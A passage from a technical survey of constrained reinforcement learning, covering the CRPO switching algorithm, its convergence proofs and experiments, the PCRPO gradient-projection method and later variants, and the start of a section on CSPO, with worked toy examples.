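CRPO has one setting of its own, a tolerance $\eta$. Each iteration goes as follows:

1. Estimate how much reward and cost each action leads to under the current policy.
2. Average these estimates over the starting states and the policy's actions, which gives an estimate of $J_C$ for every cost.
3. If every estimate is at most $d+\eta$, add the policy to a list and take one step that raises $J$.
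4. Otherwise, pick any cost that fails this test and take one step that lowers it.

At the end, CRPO picks one policy from the list at random and returns it. The steps can come from any policy optimizer, including TRPO and PPO, so CRPO needs little more code than ordinary reinforcement learning. It can start from an infeasible policy because its cost steps, like CPO's recovery step, bring the policy back within the constraints.

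Xu and colleagues argue that switching avoids the multiplier's delay, since the algorithm stops making cost updates as soon as the policy passes the test. The first violation still happens, though, because the test uses the cost of the current policy, not the cost of the policy the next step will produce.

Abrupt switching also makes training swing between the two goals. *SB-TRPO* (2025) says this motivated PCRPO, a later method that mixes the reward and cost gradients near the cost limit.

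### Cooperative stochastic approximation

The switching rule comes from convex optimization. In *Algorithms for Stochastic Optimization with Expectation Constraints*, Lan and Zhou (2016) studied how to minimize a convex function $f$ while keeping a convex function $g$ at or below zero, using only random samples to estimate both. The usual method projects every iterate onto the feasible set, which takes too much computation when $g$ is an average over random outcomes. Their method, cooperative stochastic approximation, estimates $g$ at each iteration, then takes a gradient step to reduce $f$ if the estimate is within a tolerance and to reduce $g$ otherwise. It returns the average of the iterates whose estimates were within the tolerance, weighted by step size.

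Lan and Zhou proved that about $1/\epsilon^2$ iterations bring both the objective and the constraint within $\epsilon$ of their targets. If both functions are strongly convex, $1/\epsilon$ iterations are enough. They based the method on an older one by Polyak for problems without randomness. Polyak's method returns the best point that passed the constraint check instead of an average.

Averaging works because the functions are convex. In reinforcement learning, the return is not a concave function of the policy's parameters, so averaging several good sets of parameters may produce a bad policy. CRPO therefore returns a single policy from its list. Xu and colleagues (including Lan, who also co-wrote the earlier paper) count handling several constraints as another advance over the earlier method. However, Basu and Nandy (2019), in *Optimal Convergence for Stochastic Optimization with Multiple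 Expectation Constraints*, had already extended that method to several constraints in the convex case, with the same convergence rate.

### The first updates of the three-speed robot

For their theory, Xu and colleagues use the natural policy gradient. This is the ordinary gradient multiplied by $H^{-1}$, the inverse Fisher matrix from CPO's update, so that the step size measures change in the policy and not in the parameters. If the policy has a separate parameter for every action in every state, the update has a simple formula that avoids the matrix. With step size $\alpha$, a reward step gives

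$$\pi_{t+1}(a|s)\propto\pi_t(a|s)\exp\Big(\frac{\alpha\,Q(s,a)}{1-\gamma}\Big),$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following $\pi_t$. A cost step uses $-Q_C$ in place of $Q$. Since $Q$ differs from the advantage by the same amount for every action in a state, the advantage would give the same new policy.

The table follows the three-speed robot with $\alpha=1$ and $\eta=0$.

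| Updates so far | Fast | Medium | Slow | Reward | Cost | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | 0.300 | 0.500 | 0.350 | 0.260 | Reward |
| 1 | 0.353 | 0.322 | 0.325 | 0.514 | 0.418 | Cost |
| 2 | 0.181 | 0.366 | 0.453 | 0.364 | 0.254 | Reward |
| 3 | 0.318 | 0.390 | 0.292 | 0.513 | 0.396 | Cost |
| 4 | 0.160 | 0.438 | 0.401 | 0.380 | 0.248 | Reward |

The reward step takes the cost to 0.418, as the FOCOPS update does with $\nu=0$, and the cost step brings it down to 0.254. Together, the two steps multiply each probability by $\exp(A-A_C)$, up to normalization. That is the FOCOPS formula with $\nu=1$ and $\lambda=1$. The right multiplier for this update was 0.68, so a full cost step after every reward step pushes the cost lower than it needs to go. (In a problem with many states, $Q$ changes between the two steps and the match is only approximate.)

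### Switching frequency as a multiplier

CRPO corrects this over time by taking fewer cost steps than reward steps. The probability of slow gradually falls toward zero, which leaves fast and medium. A reward step multiplies the ratio of fast to medium by $e^{0.5}$, and a cost step divides it by $e^{0.8}$. The ratio cannot grow or shrink forever, because the test would eventually select the opposite step every time. Over a long period, $n_R$ reward steps and $n_C$ cost steps must therefore satisfy $0.5\,n_R=0.8\,n_C$, or 5 cost steps for every 8 reward steps. The ratio of cost steps to reward steps, $5/8=0.625$, is the robot's Lagrange multiplier.

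More generally, suppose training hovers around one policy and all steps have the same size. The $n_R$ reward steps and $n_C$ cost steps must then cancel, so $n_R\nabla J\approx n_C\nabla J_C$, which is the first-order condition for the constrained problem with $n_C/n_R$ as the multiplier. With several costs, the frequency of steps for each cost determines its implicit multiplier. If a limit does not bind, CRPO stops taking steps for that cost and its multiplier is zero.

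Upadhyay, Moon and Hashemi (2025), in *Optimization via First-Order Switching Methods*, make a related informal argument from the other direction. If an algorithm chose a reward step with probability $1/(1+\lambda)$ and a cost step with probability $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$, its average update would be proportional to the gradient of $J-\lambda J_C$. For the robot, these probabilities are 8/13 and 5/13. They also point out that switching behaves like gradient descent on a hinge penalty with a very large weight, since the reward gradient hardly matters while the penalty is active. CRPO therefore resembles P3O with a very large $\kappa$, except that P3O checks the predicted cost of the new policy.

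The step size determines how close the robot gets to its best policy. With $\alpha=1$, it ends up cycling through 13 policies with costs from 0.250 to 0.345. The eight that pass the test have an average reward of 0.544 and an average cost of 0.271. With $\alpha=0.1$, the passing policies settle within a few hundred updates at an average reward of 0.560 and a cost of 0.296, close to the best policy's 0.5625 and 0.3.

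The frequency of cost updates matches the multiplier only if reward steps and cost steps use the same step size. TRPO instead scales each step to cover about the same KL divergence. At the best policy, the direction that raises reward fastest is opposite to the one that lowers cost fastest, so steps of equal length cancel one for one. With TRPO, about half the updates near the limit should therefore be cost updates, whatever the multiplier is. CRPO can still find the right policy, but we can no longer infer the multiplier from the frequency.

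### The theorem for small problems

The main theorem concerns problems with a finite number of states $|S|$ and actions $|A|$, where the policy has a separate parameter for each pair. CRPO runs for $T$ updates from any starting policy, using the natural policy gradient with a step size proportional to $1/\sqrt T$. Then, with high probability,

$$J(\pi^*)-\mathbb{E}[J(\pi_{\text{out}})]\quad\text{and}\quad\mathbb{E}[J_C(\pi_{\text{out}})]-d\quad\text{are at most of order}\quad\frac{\sqrt{|S||A|}}{(1-\gamma)^{1.5}\sqrt T}.$$

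Here $\pi^*$ is the best feasible policy, $\pi_{\text{out}}$ is the policy CRPO returns, and the expectation is over the random pick from the list. The tolerance $\eta$ must be of the same order as the bound. Halving the error takes four times as many updates.

CRPO also needs more data for each update. It has to estimate $Q$ accurately enough for the test to be reliable, and the theorem assumes that it uses about $T$ iterations of temporal-difference learning per update to do this. This standard method adjusts each estimate toward the observed reward plus the estimate for the next step. Over $T$ updates, the total amount of data is therefore of order $T^2$, or $1/\epsilon^4$ for an error of $\epsilon$.

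The learning step also assumes that no policy's long-run distribution over states is degenerate, so that data keep arriving from every state. This is hard to justify in a safety problem, where a good policy may never enter some states. *Policy Optimization for Constrained MDPs with Provable Fast Global Convergence* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) raises this objection to similar assumptions in other work.

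The CRPO theorem assumes that a feasible policy exists, but that policy may lie exactly at the limit, so Slater's condition is not needed. Proofs for primal-dual methods usually require a policy strictly under the limit, because otherwise the optimal multiplier can be arbitrarily large.

The constants are very loose. For the three-speed robot, the formula in the appendix gives $\eta\approx27/\sqrt T$, so a tolerance of 0.01 would take about 7.4 million updates. The formula also depends on the KL divergence from the best policy to the initial one, which is unknown in advance. This divergence is at most $\log|A|$ if the initial policy picks all actions with equal probability.

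### The two cases in the proof

Let $D_t$ be the KL divergence from $\pi^*$ to the current policy $\pi_t$, averaged over the states that $\pi^*$ visits. The proof shows that each update brings the policy closer to $\pi^*$ by an amount that depends on how bad the policy was. For a reward step and a cost step respectively,

$$\begin{aligned}\alpha\,\big(J(\pi^*)-J(\pi_t)\big)&\le D_t-D_{t+1}+e,\\ \alpha\,\big(J_C(\pi_t)-J_C(\pi^*)\big)&\le D_t-D_{t+1}+e,\end{aligned}$$

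where $e$ collects the errors from the finite step size and from estimating $Q$.

CRPO takes a cost step only when $J_C(\pi_t)$ is above $d+\eta$, apart from estimation error, and $J_C(\pi^*)$ is at most $d$. The left side of the second line is therefore at least $\alpha\eta$. If we add up all $T$ updates, every divergence except the first and last cancels, which leaves

$$\alpha\sum_{\text{passed}}\big(J(\pi^*)-J(\pi_t)\big)+\alpha\eta\,n_C\;\le\;D_0+Te,$$

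where $n_C$ is the number of cost steps. The theorem sets $\eta$ large enough for the right side to be at most $\tfrac12\alpha\eta T$. At least one policy must then have passed the test, because otherwise $n_C$ would equal $T$ and the left side would be too large.

Suppose first that the average reward of the policies on the list is at least that of $\pi^*$. Then the reward guarantee already holds. This case can occur because the tolerance allows the policies' costs to slightly exceed the limit that $\pi^*$ must satisfy.

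If they earn less on average, the sum is positive, so $\alpha\eta\,n_C$ is at most $\tfrac12\alpha\eta T$. Therefore at most half of the updates were cost steps, and the list contains at least $T/2$ policies. If we drop the second term and divide by the length of the list, we find that the average shortfall in reward is at most $\eta$.

The bound on cost is immediate in both cases, since every policy on the list was within $d+\eta$ when CRPO tested it.

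A long run will usually end up in the first case. Once the policy hovers around $d+\eta$, it is slightly over the limit and earns slightly more than $\pi^*$. If the multiplier is above 1, CRPO takes more cost steps than reward steps in the long run, which cannot happen in the second case. So we should expect CRPO to exceed the limit by about $\eta$. With $\eta=0.01$ and very small steps, the robot would settle at a cost of about 0.31 and a reward of about 0.569. A designer who cannot accept this could set CRPO's limit to $d-\eta$ and give up a little reward.

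### The neural-network version

A second theorem replaces the table of parameters with a neural network of one hidden layer, $m$ units wide. Training changes only the weights into the hidden layer and keeps them within a fixed distance of their starting values. A network of the same shape estimates $Q$. The bounds on reward and cost then become

$$O\Big(\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)\sqrt T}\Big)+O\Big(\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^{2.5}\,m^{1/8}}\Big),$$

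up to a logarithmic factor in the second term. This term is the error from using a network of limited size, and more training does not reduce it.

The second term shrinks slowly with the network width $m$, and halving it takes a network 256 times as wide. With $\gamma=0.99$, its factor $(1-\gamma)^{-2.5}$ is also large, at 100,000, whereas an agent that earns at most 1 per step can never have a return above 100. Ignoring constants, $m$ would have to exceed $10^{24}$ for the bound to be informative.

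The first term may also be too small. The theorem's tolerance includes $m/\sqrt T$, but the stated bound on the violation has only $1/\sqrt T$. A policy can pass the test while exceeding the limit by the whole tolerance, so the bound should probably include the factor $m$ too. If so, wider networks would need more updates.

Jain, Vaswani and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Painless Policy Optimization for Constrained MDPs*, also object that CRPO can amplify errors in approximate value estimates, potentially without limit. They make the same criticism of the natural-gradient primal-dual method, the main alternative with a comparable proof.

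### Other optimizers and other policies

Both theorems assume natural-gradient steps, so they don't cover plain gradient steps or PPO, the versions that would make CRPO a first-order method for large networks. PPO steps can behave quite differently because their size depends on the clipping band. If the robot fully maximizes PPO's clipped objective at each update, a reward step changes its cost to 0.312, and the next cost step changes it to 0.174 or less.

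Xu and colleagues say that similar results hold for TRPO, since it is a natural gradient method with an adaptive step size. However, their proof would need some changes because it adds up updates of equal size. If the sizes vary, each policy is weighted in proportion to its step size, and the random choice of policy would have to use the same weights, as Lan and Zhou's average does.

The guarantee also does not apply to the last policy, which is the one people normally deploy. *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) describes the guarantee as average convergence. In the robot's cycle with $\alpha=1$, five of the 13 policies are over the limit, and training could stop at any of them. A user could test the last policy and go back to an earlier one if it fails, but the theorem does not guarantee how much reward that earlier policy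 earns.

Random selection has drawbacks too. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, criticize guarantees for mixtures of past policies because storing them all takes a lot of memory, and they prove results for the final policy of a primal-dual method. CRPO can avoid the memory problem by saving only one policy. When the $n$th policy passes, it replaces the saved one with probability $1/n$, which gives every policy on the list the same chance of being the final pick. But the list includes policies from early in training, so a single pick may earn much less reward than the list's average.

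Finally, the theorem does not bound the costs the agent incurs while it learns. Policies that fail the test never enter the list, so the bound excludes their costs, however high. This matters a great deal for a robot that learns in the real world, but little in a simulator.

### The 2021 experiments

Xu and colleagues tested CRPO on two simple control problems, each with two constraints. In Cartpole, the agent earns a reward of 1 for every step it keeps a pole balanced on a moving cart, for up to 200 steps. One cost counts the steps the cart spends in five narrow bands of the track, and the other counts the steps in which the pole leans more than 6 degrees. In Acrobot, the agent swings a two-link arm and earns reward when its tip reaches a certain height. One cost penalizes applying torque while the first link swings in a forbidden direction, and the other does the same for the second link.

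The CRPO paper compares CRPO with the primal-dual method from the CPO paper on Cartpole and Acrobot, using ten random seeds and networks with two hidden layers of 128 units. CRPO's tolerance was 0.5 on both problems. For the primal-dual method, the paper reports results with the best of several learning rates for the multiplier, which was 0.005 for Cartpole and 0.0005 for Acrobot.

CRPO brought the costs within their limits sooner than the primal-dual method and then kept them almost exactly at those limits. The primal-dual method eventually satisfied the constraints too, but it alternated between enforcing them too strongly and too weakly, and it earned less reward.

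CRPO and the multiplier method both used TRPO for their policy updates. This makes the comparison between them fair, but TRPO is a second-order optimizer, so the results don't show how well CRPO works with updates that need less computation. The only other method in the comparison was TRPO without constraints. Xu and colleagues did not test CRPO against the steadier multiplier that Stooke and colleagues had proposed in 2020.

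The CRPO paper also presents the method as easy to tune. On Acrobot, its learning curves were almost the same for five values of the tolerance $\eta$ between 0.5 and 10. An episode lasts 500 steps and each cost can reach 500, so even a tolerance of 10 may be small next to the limits, which would help explain the similarity.

Jain and colleagues, however, found that CRPO's reward and constraint violation varied widely with its settings on a small gridworld where the algorithms had access to the exact model. The same was true of the primal-dual method. They were proposing a competing algorithm with fewer settings, so they had a reason to look for this weakness. Their finding is compatible with the Acrobot result, because the Acrobot test varied only the tolerance and kept the optimizer's settings fixed.

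### CRPO's rate and later primal-dual rates

Xu and colleagues also claimed a theoretical advantage over primal-dual methods. With function approximation, where the policy lacks a separate parameter for each state and action, the best rate they cited for a primal-dual method's constraint violation after $T$ updates was $T^{-1/4}$, compared with $T^{-1/2}$ for CRPO. Ignoring constants, 10,000 updates would reduce the violation to 0.1 at the slower rate and 0.01 at the faster one. They took CRPO's faster drop in costs in their experiments as confirmation.

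The slower rate came from the proof, not the algorithm. A 2020 analysis of the natural-gradient primal-dual method proved a rate of $1/\sqrt T$ for a tabular parameterization but a slower one for function approximation. *Convergence and Sample Complexity of Natural Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), an extended version of that analysis, calls the slower rate sub-optimal and proves $1/\sqrt T$ for both reward and violation with function approximation, up to an approximation error. The sample-based version of the method needs about $1/\epsilon^4$ trajectories, the same order in $\epsilon$ as CRPO's data requirement.

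Liu and colleagues later proved a faster rate, $\log(T)/T$, for another primal-dual method, which takes several policy steps between changes of the multiplier. Their proof assumes a table of parameters and exact values for $Q$. After 10,000 updates, this rate would give an error of about 0.001, again ignoring constants. With sampled data, their method needs about $1/\epsilon^3$ samples, while CRPO needs $1/\epsilon^4$.

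In *Global Convergence for Average Reward Constrained MDPs with Primal-Dual Actor Critic Algorithm*, Xu, Ganesh and colleagues (2025) proved a rate of about $1/\sqrt T$ for general policies, where $T$ counts environment steps rather than policy updates. Reaching an error of $\epsilon$ therefore takes only about $1/\epsilon^2$ steps. However, their setting is different. The agent maximizes average reward per step without discounting, and the algorithm must be given a measure of how quickly the starting state stops affecting the environment.

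CRPO's convergence rate may be hard to improve. On smooth convex problems, ordinary gradient descent needs about $1/\epsilon$ iterations, but Upadhyay and colleagues could prove only a $1/\epsilon^2$ bound for the switching method. They argue that the slower rate is inherent because the update jumps from one gradient to the other at the constraint limit, even when both functions are smooth.

CRPO still has one advantage that these rates don't show. As long as the cost estimates are accurate, every policy it can return is within $\eta$ of the limit. *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (Müller, Alatur and colleagues, 2024) points out that the usual primal-dual bounds apply to the average violation over all the policies in training, so several overly cautious policies can offset one with a very high cost. This happened with the idealized PPO-Lagrangian robot. Its average violation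 is zero, but a random pick from its cycle returns the fast policy, with a cost of 1, one time in eight. CRPO would never put that policy on the list it picks from.

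## PCRPO: combining reward and cost gradients near the limit

CRPO's hard switch makes the policy swing back and forth across the cost limit, which wastes updates when raising reward conflicts with lowering cost. In the three-speed robot's first two updates, the cost step undid most of the reward step's gain.

Upadhyay and colleagues attribute such swings to how abrupt the switch is. They replaced it with a smooth switch whose steepness they could adjust, and tested it on random quadratic functions of ten variables. Both the objective and the constraint began to oscillate after about 20 iterations, as the iterates neared the feasible region, and a steeper switch made the oscillations larger.

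*Balance Reward and Safety Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, Sel and colleagues, 2024) proposed PCRPO, which improves reward and cost together when the policy is close to the cost limit. It uses ideas from gradient manipulation, a family of methods for training one network on several tasks whose gradients conflict.

### Three zones around the limit

PCRPO adds two slack values to CRPO's rule, an upper one $h^+\ge0$ and a lower one $h^-\le0$. They divide the possible costs into three zones.

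| Estimated cost of the current policy | Update |
|---|---|
| Above $d+h^+$ | Lower the cost |
| Between $d+h^-$ and $d+h^+$ | Combine both gradients |
| Below $d+h^-$ | Raise the reward |

If both slack values are zero, the middle zone disappears and the rule is CRPO's with no tolerance. (The paper's text swaps two special cases, but its pseudocode agrees with the table. So does *Enhancing Efficiency of Safe Reinforcement Learning via Sample Manipulation* (2024), a later method built on PCRPO.)

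### The combined update

Let $g_r=\nabla J$ be the direction that raises the reward fastest and $g_c=-\nabla J_C$ the direction that lowers the cost fastest. If their inner product is zero or positive, PCRPO follows their average, $\tfrac12(g_r+g_c)$. If it is negative, the gradients conflict, and PCRPO first removes from each one the part that opposes the other:

$$g_r^+=g_r-\frac{g_r\cdot g_c}{|g_c|^2}\,g_c,\qquad g_c^+=g_c-\frac{g_r\cdot g_c}{|g_r|^2}\,g_r,\qquad g=\tfrac12\big(g_r^++g_c^+\big).$$

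The projected reward gradient $g_r^+$ is at right angles to $g_c$, so a small step along it raises the reward without changing the cost. Similarly, a small step along $g_c^+$ lowers the cost without changing the reward.

Suppose a policy has two parameters, with $g_r=(3,0)$ and $g_c=(-1,1)$. The inner product is $-3$, so the gradients conflict. The projections are $g_r^+=(1.5,1.5)$ and $g_c^+=(0,1)$, and their average is $(0.75,1.25)$. The table gives the initial change in reward and cost per unit of step size.

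| Update | Direction | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only | (3, 0) | +9 | +3 |
| Cost only | (−1, 1) | −3 | −2 |
| Plain average | (1, 0.5) | +3 | +0.5 |
| PCRPO | (0.75, 1.25) | +2.25 | −0.5 |

Only PCRPO's direction improves both the reward and the cost. If $g_c$ were $(1,1)$ instead, the inner product of the two gradients would be 3, and their plain average, $(2,0.5)$, would raise the reward by 6 and lower the cost by 2.5.

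Gu and colleagues justify the projection differently, arguing that it produces a longer update than the plain average when the gradients conflict. This is not always true. With $g_r=(4,0)$ and $g_c=(-1,0.5)$, the projected update has length 1.12 and the plain average has length 1.52. The table provides a better argument, since a long step is no use if it raises the cost.

That argument holds for ordinary gradients, but PCRPO applies the formulas to natural gradients. The property carries over only if the inner products include the Fisher matrix $H$, which the published formulas leave out. If we use the three-speed robot's advantages as its natural gradients, PCRPO's first combined step raises the reward by 0.019 per unit of step size but also raises the cost, by 0.0006. The error is small here, but the projection doesn't strictly rule out a conflict.

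### Where the policy comes to rest

If $\phi$ is the angle between two conflicting gradients $g_r$ and $g_c$, the combined update raises the reward at a rate of $\tfrac12|g_r|^2\sin^2\phi$ and lowers the cost at a rate of $\tfrac12|g_c|^2\sin^2\phi$. Both rates approach zero as the gradients approach opposite directions.

If the limit binds at the best feasible policy, the gradients there are exactly opposite. PCRPO can therefore settle at that policy, whereas CRPO would keep stepping back and forth. But the gradients are also opposite at every other policy that can gain reward only by incurring more cost, and PCRPO can stop at any of these whose cost is inside the slack zone.

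Suppose the slack values are $\pm0.05$ for the three-speed robot. Once the probability of slow has fallen to zero, the robot can only shift probability between fast and medium, so the reward and cost gradients are exactly opposite. PCRPO can then stop at any cost from 0.25 to 0.35, with a reward between 0.531 and 0.594. To end at the limit, it has to shrink the slack during training.

### What the theorems prove

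Gu and colleagues prove that each combined update increases $f=J-J_C$. They assume exact gradients that change at a rate of at most $L$, and a step size $\alpha\le1/L$. For conflicting gradients, their lower bound simplifies to

$$f(\theta_{t+1})-f(\theta_t)\ge\frac{\alpha\sin^2\phi}{8}\big(3|g_r|^2+3|g_c|^2+2\,g_r\cdot g_c\big).$$

The theorem doesn't support their conclusion that PCRPO converges to the optimal performance. The function $f$ gives cost a fixed weight of 1 and does not involve the limit $d$. For the three-speed robot, $f$ is highest when the robot always chooses medium, which leaves a third of the allowed cost unused. The theorem also omits the reward-only and cost-only zones, so it doesn't cover runs that move between zones, and it gives no convergence rate. CRPO's theorem, by contrast, compares the returned policy with the best feasible one.

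A large gain in one goal can increase $f$ even if the other goal gets worse. Hao, Liu and Xu (2026) make this criticism in *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* and propose different weights, described below.

### Noisy gradients

PCRPO estimates both gradients from a limited number of trajectories. The weights on the gradients depend on the same noisy estimates, so errors in the weights and gradients are correlated and do not average out.

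Suppose the true gradients are $g_r=(1,0)$ and $g_c=(0,1)$, which do not conflict, so the correct update is $(0.5,0.5)$. Suppose also that noise makes the estimate of $g_r$ equal to $(1,2)$ half the time and $(1,-2)$ the other half, so it is still right on average. In the first case there is no conflict and the update is $(0.5,1.5)$. In the second, the gradients conflict, so PCRPO projects them and the update is $(0.7,0.1)$. The average update is $(0.6,0.8)$, which leans toward lowering the cost.

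Gu and colleagues cite a 2022 result that such a bias can stop gradient manipulation from converging. They reduce the noise by running enough temporal-difference learning before each update to make the estimates of $Q$ accurate. This leaves the projection formula unchanged but takes more computation and data per update. *Safe and Balanced* (2024) extends CRPO's switching rule to problems with several rewards and includes a step to reduce the same correlation.

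### The 2024 experiments

Gu and colleagues first compared PCRPO with CRPO on two tasks from their own benchmark, Safety-MuJoCo. In one, a robot learns to walk fast, with a cost for the energy its movements use. In the other, a humanoid learns to stand up, with a cost for large actions and forces. The cost limits were 40 and 1,200, respectively, with slack values of $\pm5$ and $\pm300$. Safety updates began only after 640,000 steps, to encourage exploration. PCRPO earned more reward than CRPO and did better on cost in both tasks.

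Further experiments in OmniSafe compared PCRPO with PCPO, CUP and PPO-Lagrangian on robots with a speed limit. Each step above the speed limit had a cost of 1, and training lasted ten million steps. On Hopper, with a cost limit of 25, PCRPO earned the most reward and stayed within the limit, while CUP and PPO-Lagrangian had difficulty doing so. On Ant, the cost limit was only 0.5. PCRPO met it with a reward comparable to the others', PCPO met it with less reward, and CUP and PPO-Lagrangian did not meet it.

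These results are hard to judge because the paper presents them as learning curves without final scores and does not give the number of random seeds. In an additional comparison, every method used a learning rate of 0.001, and CUP and PPO-Lagrangian did badly. PCRPO had already used that rate in the main tests, while the other two had used 0.0003, so this comparison is weak evidence about which method is better. PCRPO's rule needs only gradients, but the version tested on OmniSafe was a second-order method that used 15 conjugate gradient iterations per update.

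*Robust Gymnasium* (2025), which Gu co-wrote, compared PCRPO with CRPO on a walking robot after adding random noise to the actions or to the observed cost. CRPO's performance fell quickly, while PCRPO did better with noise than without it.

### Sensitivity to the slack values

PCRPO has two slack values to set, in units of cost, instead of a multiplier. Gu and colleagues chose them separately for each task, using $\pm0.25$ for Ant, and 0 and $-9$ for Hopper.

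On the walking task, Gu and colleagues tried four settings:

- With $h^+=\infty$ and $h^-=0$, PCRPO never takes a pure cost step. It combines the gradients whenever the policy is over the limit.
- With $h^+=20$, shrinking during training, and $h^-=0$, it combines the gradients only above the limit.
- With both values fixed at $\pm20$, the cost settled at "the boundary", probably the edge of the slack zone.
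- With both values starting at $\pm20$ and shrinking, the cost settled at the limit and the reward stayed high.

They report that all four balanced reward and safety better than CRPO. The first setting is risky because it allows a policy to stop at any cost above the limit. That setting also used a larger KL step for combined updates, 0.05 instead of 0.01, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of slack.

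The paper's text describes the slack as decreasing to zero, but the pseudocode subtracts $1/T$ of the current slack at each of $T$ updates, which leaves about 37% of the initial slack at the end.

In a separate test on the humanoid, PCRPO beat a version that projected only the cost gradient. Gu and colleagues attribute that version to "gradient surgery", a 2020 method by Yu and colleagues. But gradient surgery projects every conflicting gradient, so with two objectives it gives the same update direction as PCRPO.

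### Other ways to soften the switch

Upadhyay and colleagues (2025) mix the gradients according to how close the policy is to the limit, rather than whether the gradients conflict. Their soft switching method uses only the objective's gradient up to a violation of $\epsilon/2$, where $\epsilon$ is the tolerated violation. As the violation grows from there, the method shifts weight steadily to the constraint's gradient, and at $\epsilon$ it uses only that gradient.

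This gives the method a definite resting point. For the three-speed robot, the two gradients balance when the cost gradient's weight is $5/13$, which happens at a violation of about $0.69\epsilon$. PCRPO has no such point because its update does not depend on where in the slack zone the policy lies.

For convex functions, Upadhyay and colleagues prove that soft switching needs about $1/\epsilon^2$ iterations. This is the same order as hard switching, but their bound for soft switching is four times as large for the same $\epsilon$. In their quadratic experiments, soft switching still converged faster and more smoothly. When they fitted the objective's error to a power of the iteration count, the exponent was 4.5 for soft switching and 1.8 for hard switching. They did not test soft switching on reinforcement learning. When there are several constraints, they apply the rule to the one with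 the largest violation.

*SB-TRPO* is for problems where any cost is unacceptable. It computes one TRPO step for reward and one for cost, then mixes them with just enough weight on the cost step to achieve a set fraction (75% in the tests) of that step's predicted cost reduction. The paper proves that, for finite problems and an exact version of the update, the cost converges to the lowest possible value and the reward to the best available at that cost.

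The experiments covered seven Safety Gymnasium tasks with five seeds each. On the task where a car drives in a circle, 99% of episodes had no cost, as with CPO, but the reward was 7.5 compared with CPO's 0.96. On the car's goal task, only 66% of episodes had no cost. The experiments did not include CRPO or PCRPO. The method does not directly support a cost limit above zero.

Hao and colleagues keep PCRPO's projections but weight each projected gradient in inverse proportion to the length of the original gradient. In the two-parameter example, this gives the cost projection a weight of 0.68 and the reward projection 0.32. Hao and colleagues prove that every update with conflicting gradients then improves both objectives, at a step size that doesn't depend on the angle between the gradients or their relative lengths. The proof assumes exact, smooth gradients that are not exactly opposite. When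 the gradients are nearly opposite, the algorithm uses only the cost gradient.

CCPO also replaces expected cost with a learned measure of the risk of future violations. It has no cost limit and always tries to reduce this risk. The CCPO paper compares it with PCRPO on four Safety Gymnasium goal tasks with five seeds.

| Robot | PCRPO violations | PCRPO return | CCPO violations | CCPO return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
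| Point | 42.8% | 22.0 | 4.9% | 23.7 |
| Car | 11.9% | 24.9 | 0.5% | 28.6 |
| Doggo | 16.8% | 8.8 | 0.3% | 25.1 |
| Racecar | 6.6% | 15.2 | 4.5% | 13.9 |

CCPO had fewer violations than PCRPO on every task and a higher return on three. Measuring violations favours CCPO, because PCRPO is designed to keep the average cost under a limit, which it can do while violating constraints in many episodes. CCPO also changes both the weights and the safety measure, so we can't tell from the table how much the new weights helped.

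### Noisy tests, many clients and uncertain dynamics

Several later methods keep the hard switch but change other parts of the algorithm. *SPiDR* (2025) trains robots in simulation for use in the real world. It combines CRPO's switch with SAC, an algorithm that reuses old data, and uses a learned cost estimate to choose whether each gradient step improves reward or cost.

Noise can also make the switch choose the wrong objective. *Variance Reduction for Stochastic Switching in Functionally Constrained Federated Optimization* (2026) therefore bases the switch on a running estimate of the constraint that combines new and old data. On Cartpole with a safety budget, reward rose faster than when the switch used only the latest estimate. The data in this setting come from several clients, such as separate devices. *First-Order Softmax Weighted Switching Gradient Method for Distributed Stochastic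 Minimax Optimization* (2026) requires the constraint to hold even for the worst-off client.

*Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) adapts CRPO to environments with uncertain dynamics. A policy must satisfy every constraint under the worst dynamics in a given set, and its reward is also evaluated in the worst case over that set.

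They show that multipliers can fail in this setting. In their example, an agent earns reward in one state but must spend enough time in another, and the probability of moving between them is uncertain. No single environment is the worst case for both reward and constraint, because frequent moves are worst for the reward and rare moves are worst for the constraint. Their numerical version requires a constraint value of 1, but the most any policy can reach is 0.22. With a reachable requirement of 0.1, their formulas give a best reward of 1.727, while the dual problem gives 1.755. The gap is small, but no multiplier makes the best policy optimal for the combined objective.

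RRPO, the algorithm of Ma and colleagues, avoids multipliers by switching between reward steps and constraint steps. It also records the best reward so far from a policy that satisfies the constraints, and takes a reward step if the reward falls too far below that record. They prove that after $T$ updates the reward shortfall and the constraint violation are both of order $1/\sqrt T+c$, where $c$ measures how much the possible dynamics differ. The proof assumes accurate worst-case value estimates and a minimum probability of visiting every state.

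More training does not remove the $c$ term. The first version of the paper omitted it because of an error in the proof, which was found in a discussion during review. Ma and colleagues concede that ordinary CRPO should have the same kind of bound, so the theorem does not show a clear advantage for RRPO.

In a small gridworld experiment, CRPO and RRPO were trained without slipping and then tested on slippery ground. CRPO learned the shortest path, which risks breaking the constraint when the agent slips, while RRPO learned a longer path that stays safe.

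## CSPO: scaling the correction by how steeply the cost changes

Unlike CRPO and PCRPO, which avoid the slow multiplier by not using one, Constraint-Sensitive Policy Optimization (CSPO) keeps the multiplier and adds a penalty that acts as soon as the policy is over the limit. Belouadah and colleagues, who presented CSPO at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, scale this penalty by how sharply the cost changes with the network's parameters.

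### The shortest way back to the limit

Let $g(\theta)=J_C(\pi_\theta)-d$ be the excess over the cost limit for a network with parameters $\theta$. After a small change $\Delta$ to $\theta$, the excess is about $g+\nabla g^\top\Delta$. CSPO starts from the smallest change that makes this estimate zero.

Only the part of $\Delta$ that lies along $\nabla g$ affects the estimate, and any sideways part just makes the step longer. The smallest change therefore has the form $-c\,\nabla g$. Substituting it gives $g-c\,\|\nabla g\|^2=0$, so

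$$\Delta=-\frac{g}{\|\nabla g\|^2}\,\nabla g,\qquad \|\Delta\|=\frac{g}{\|\nabla g\|}.$$

The gradient length $\|\nabla g\|$ measures how much the cost falls per unit of distance in the direction of steepest descent. The policy therefore has to move further to remove a given amount of cost where the gradient is small. Ordinary gradient descent on the cost instead takes its longest steps where the gradient is largest.

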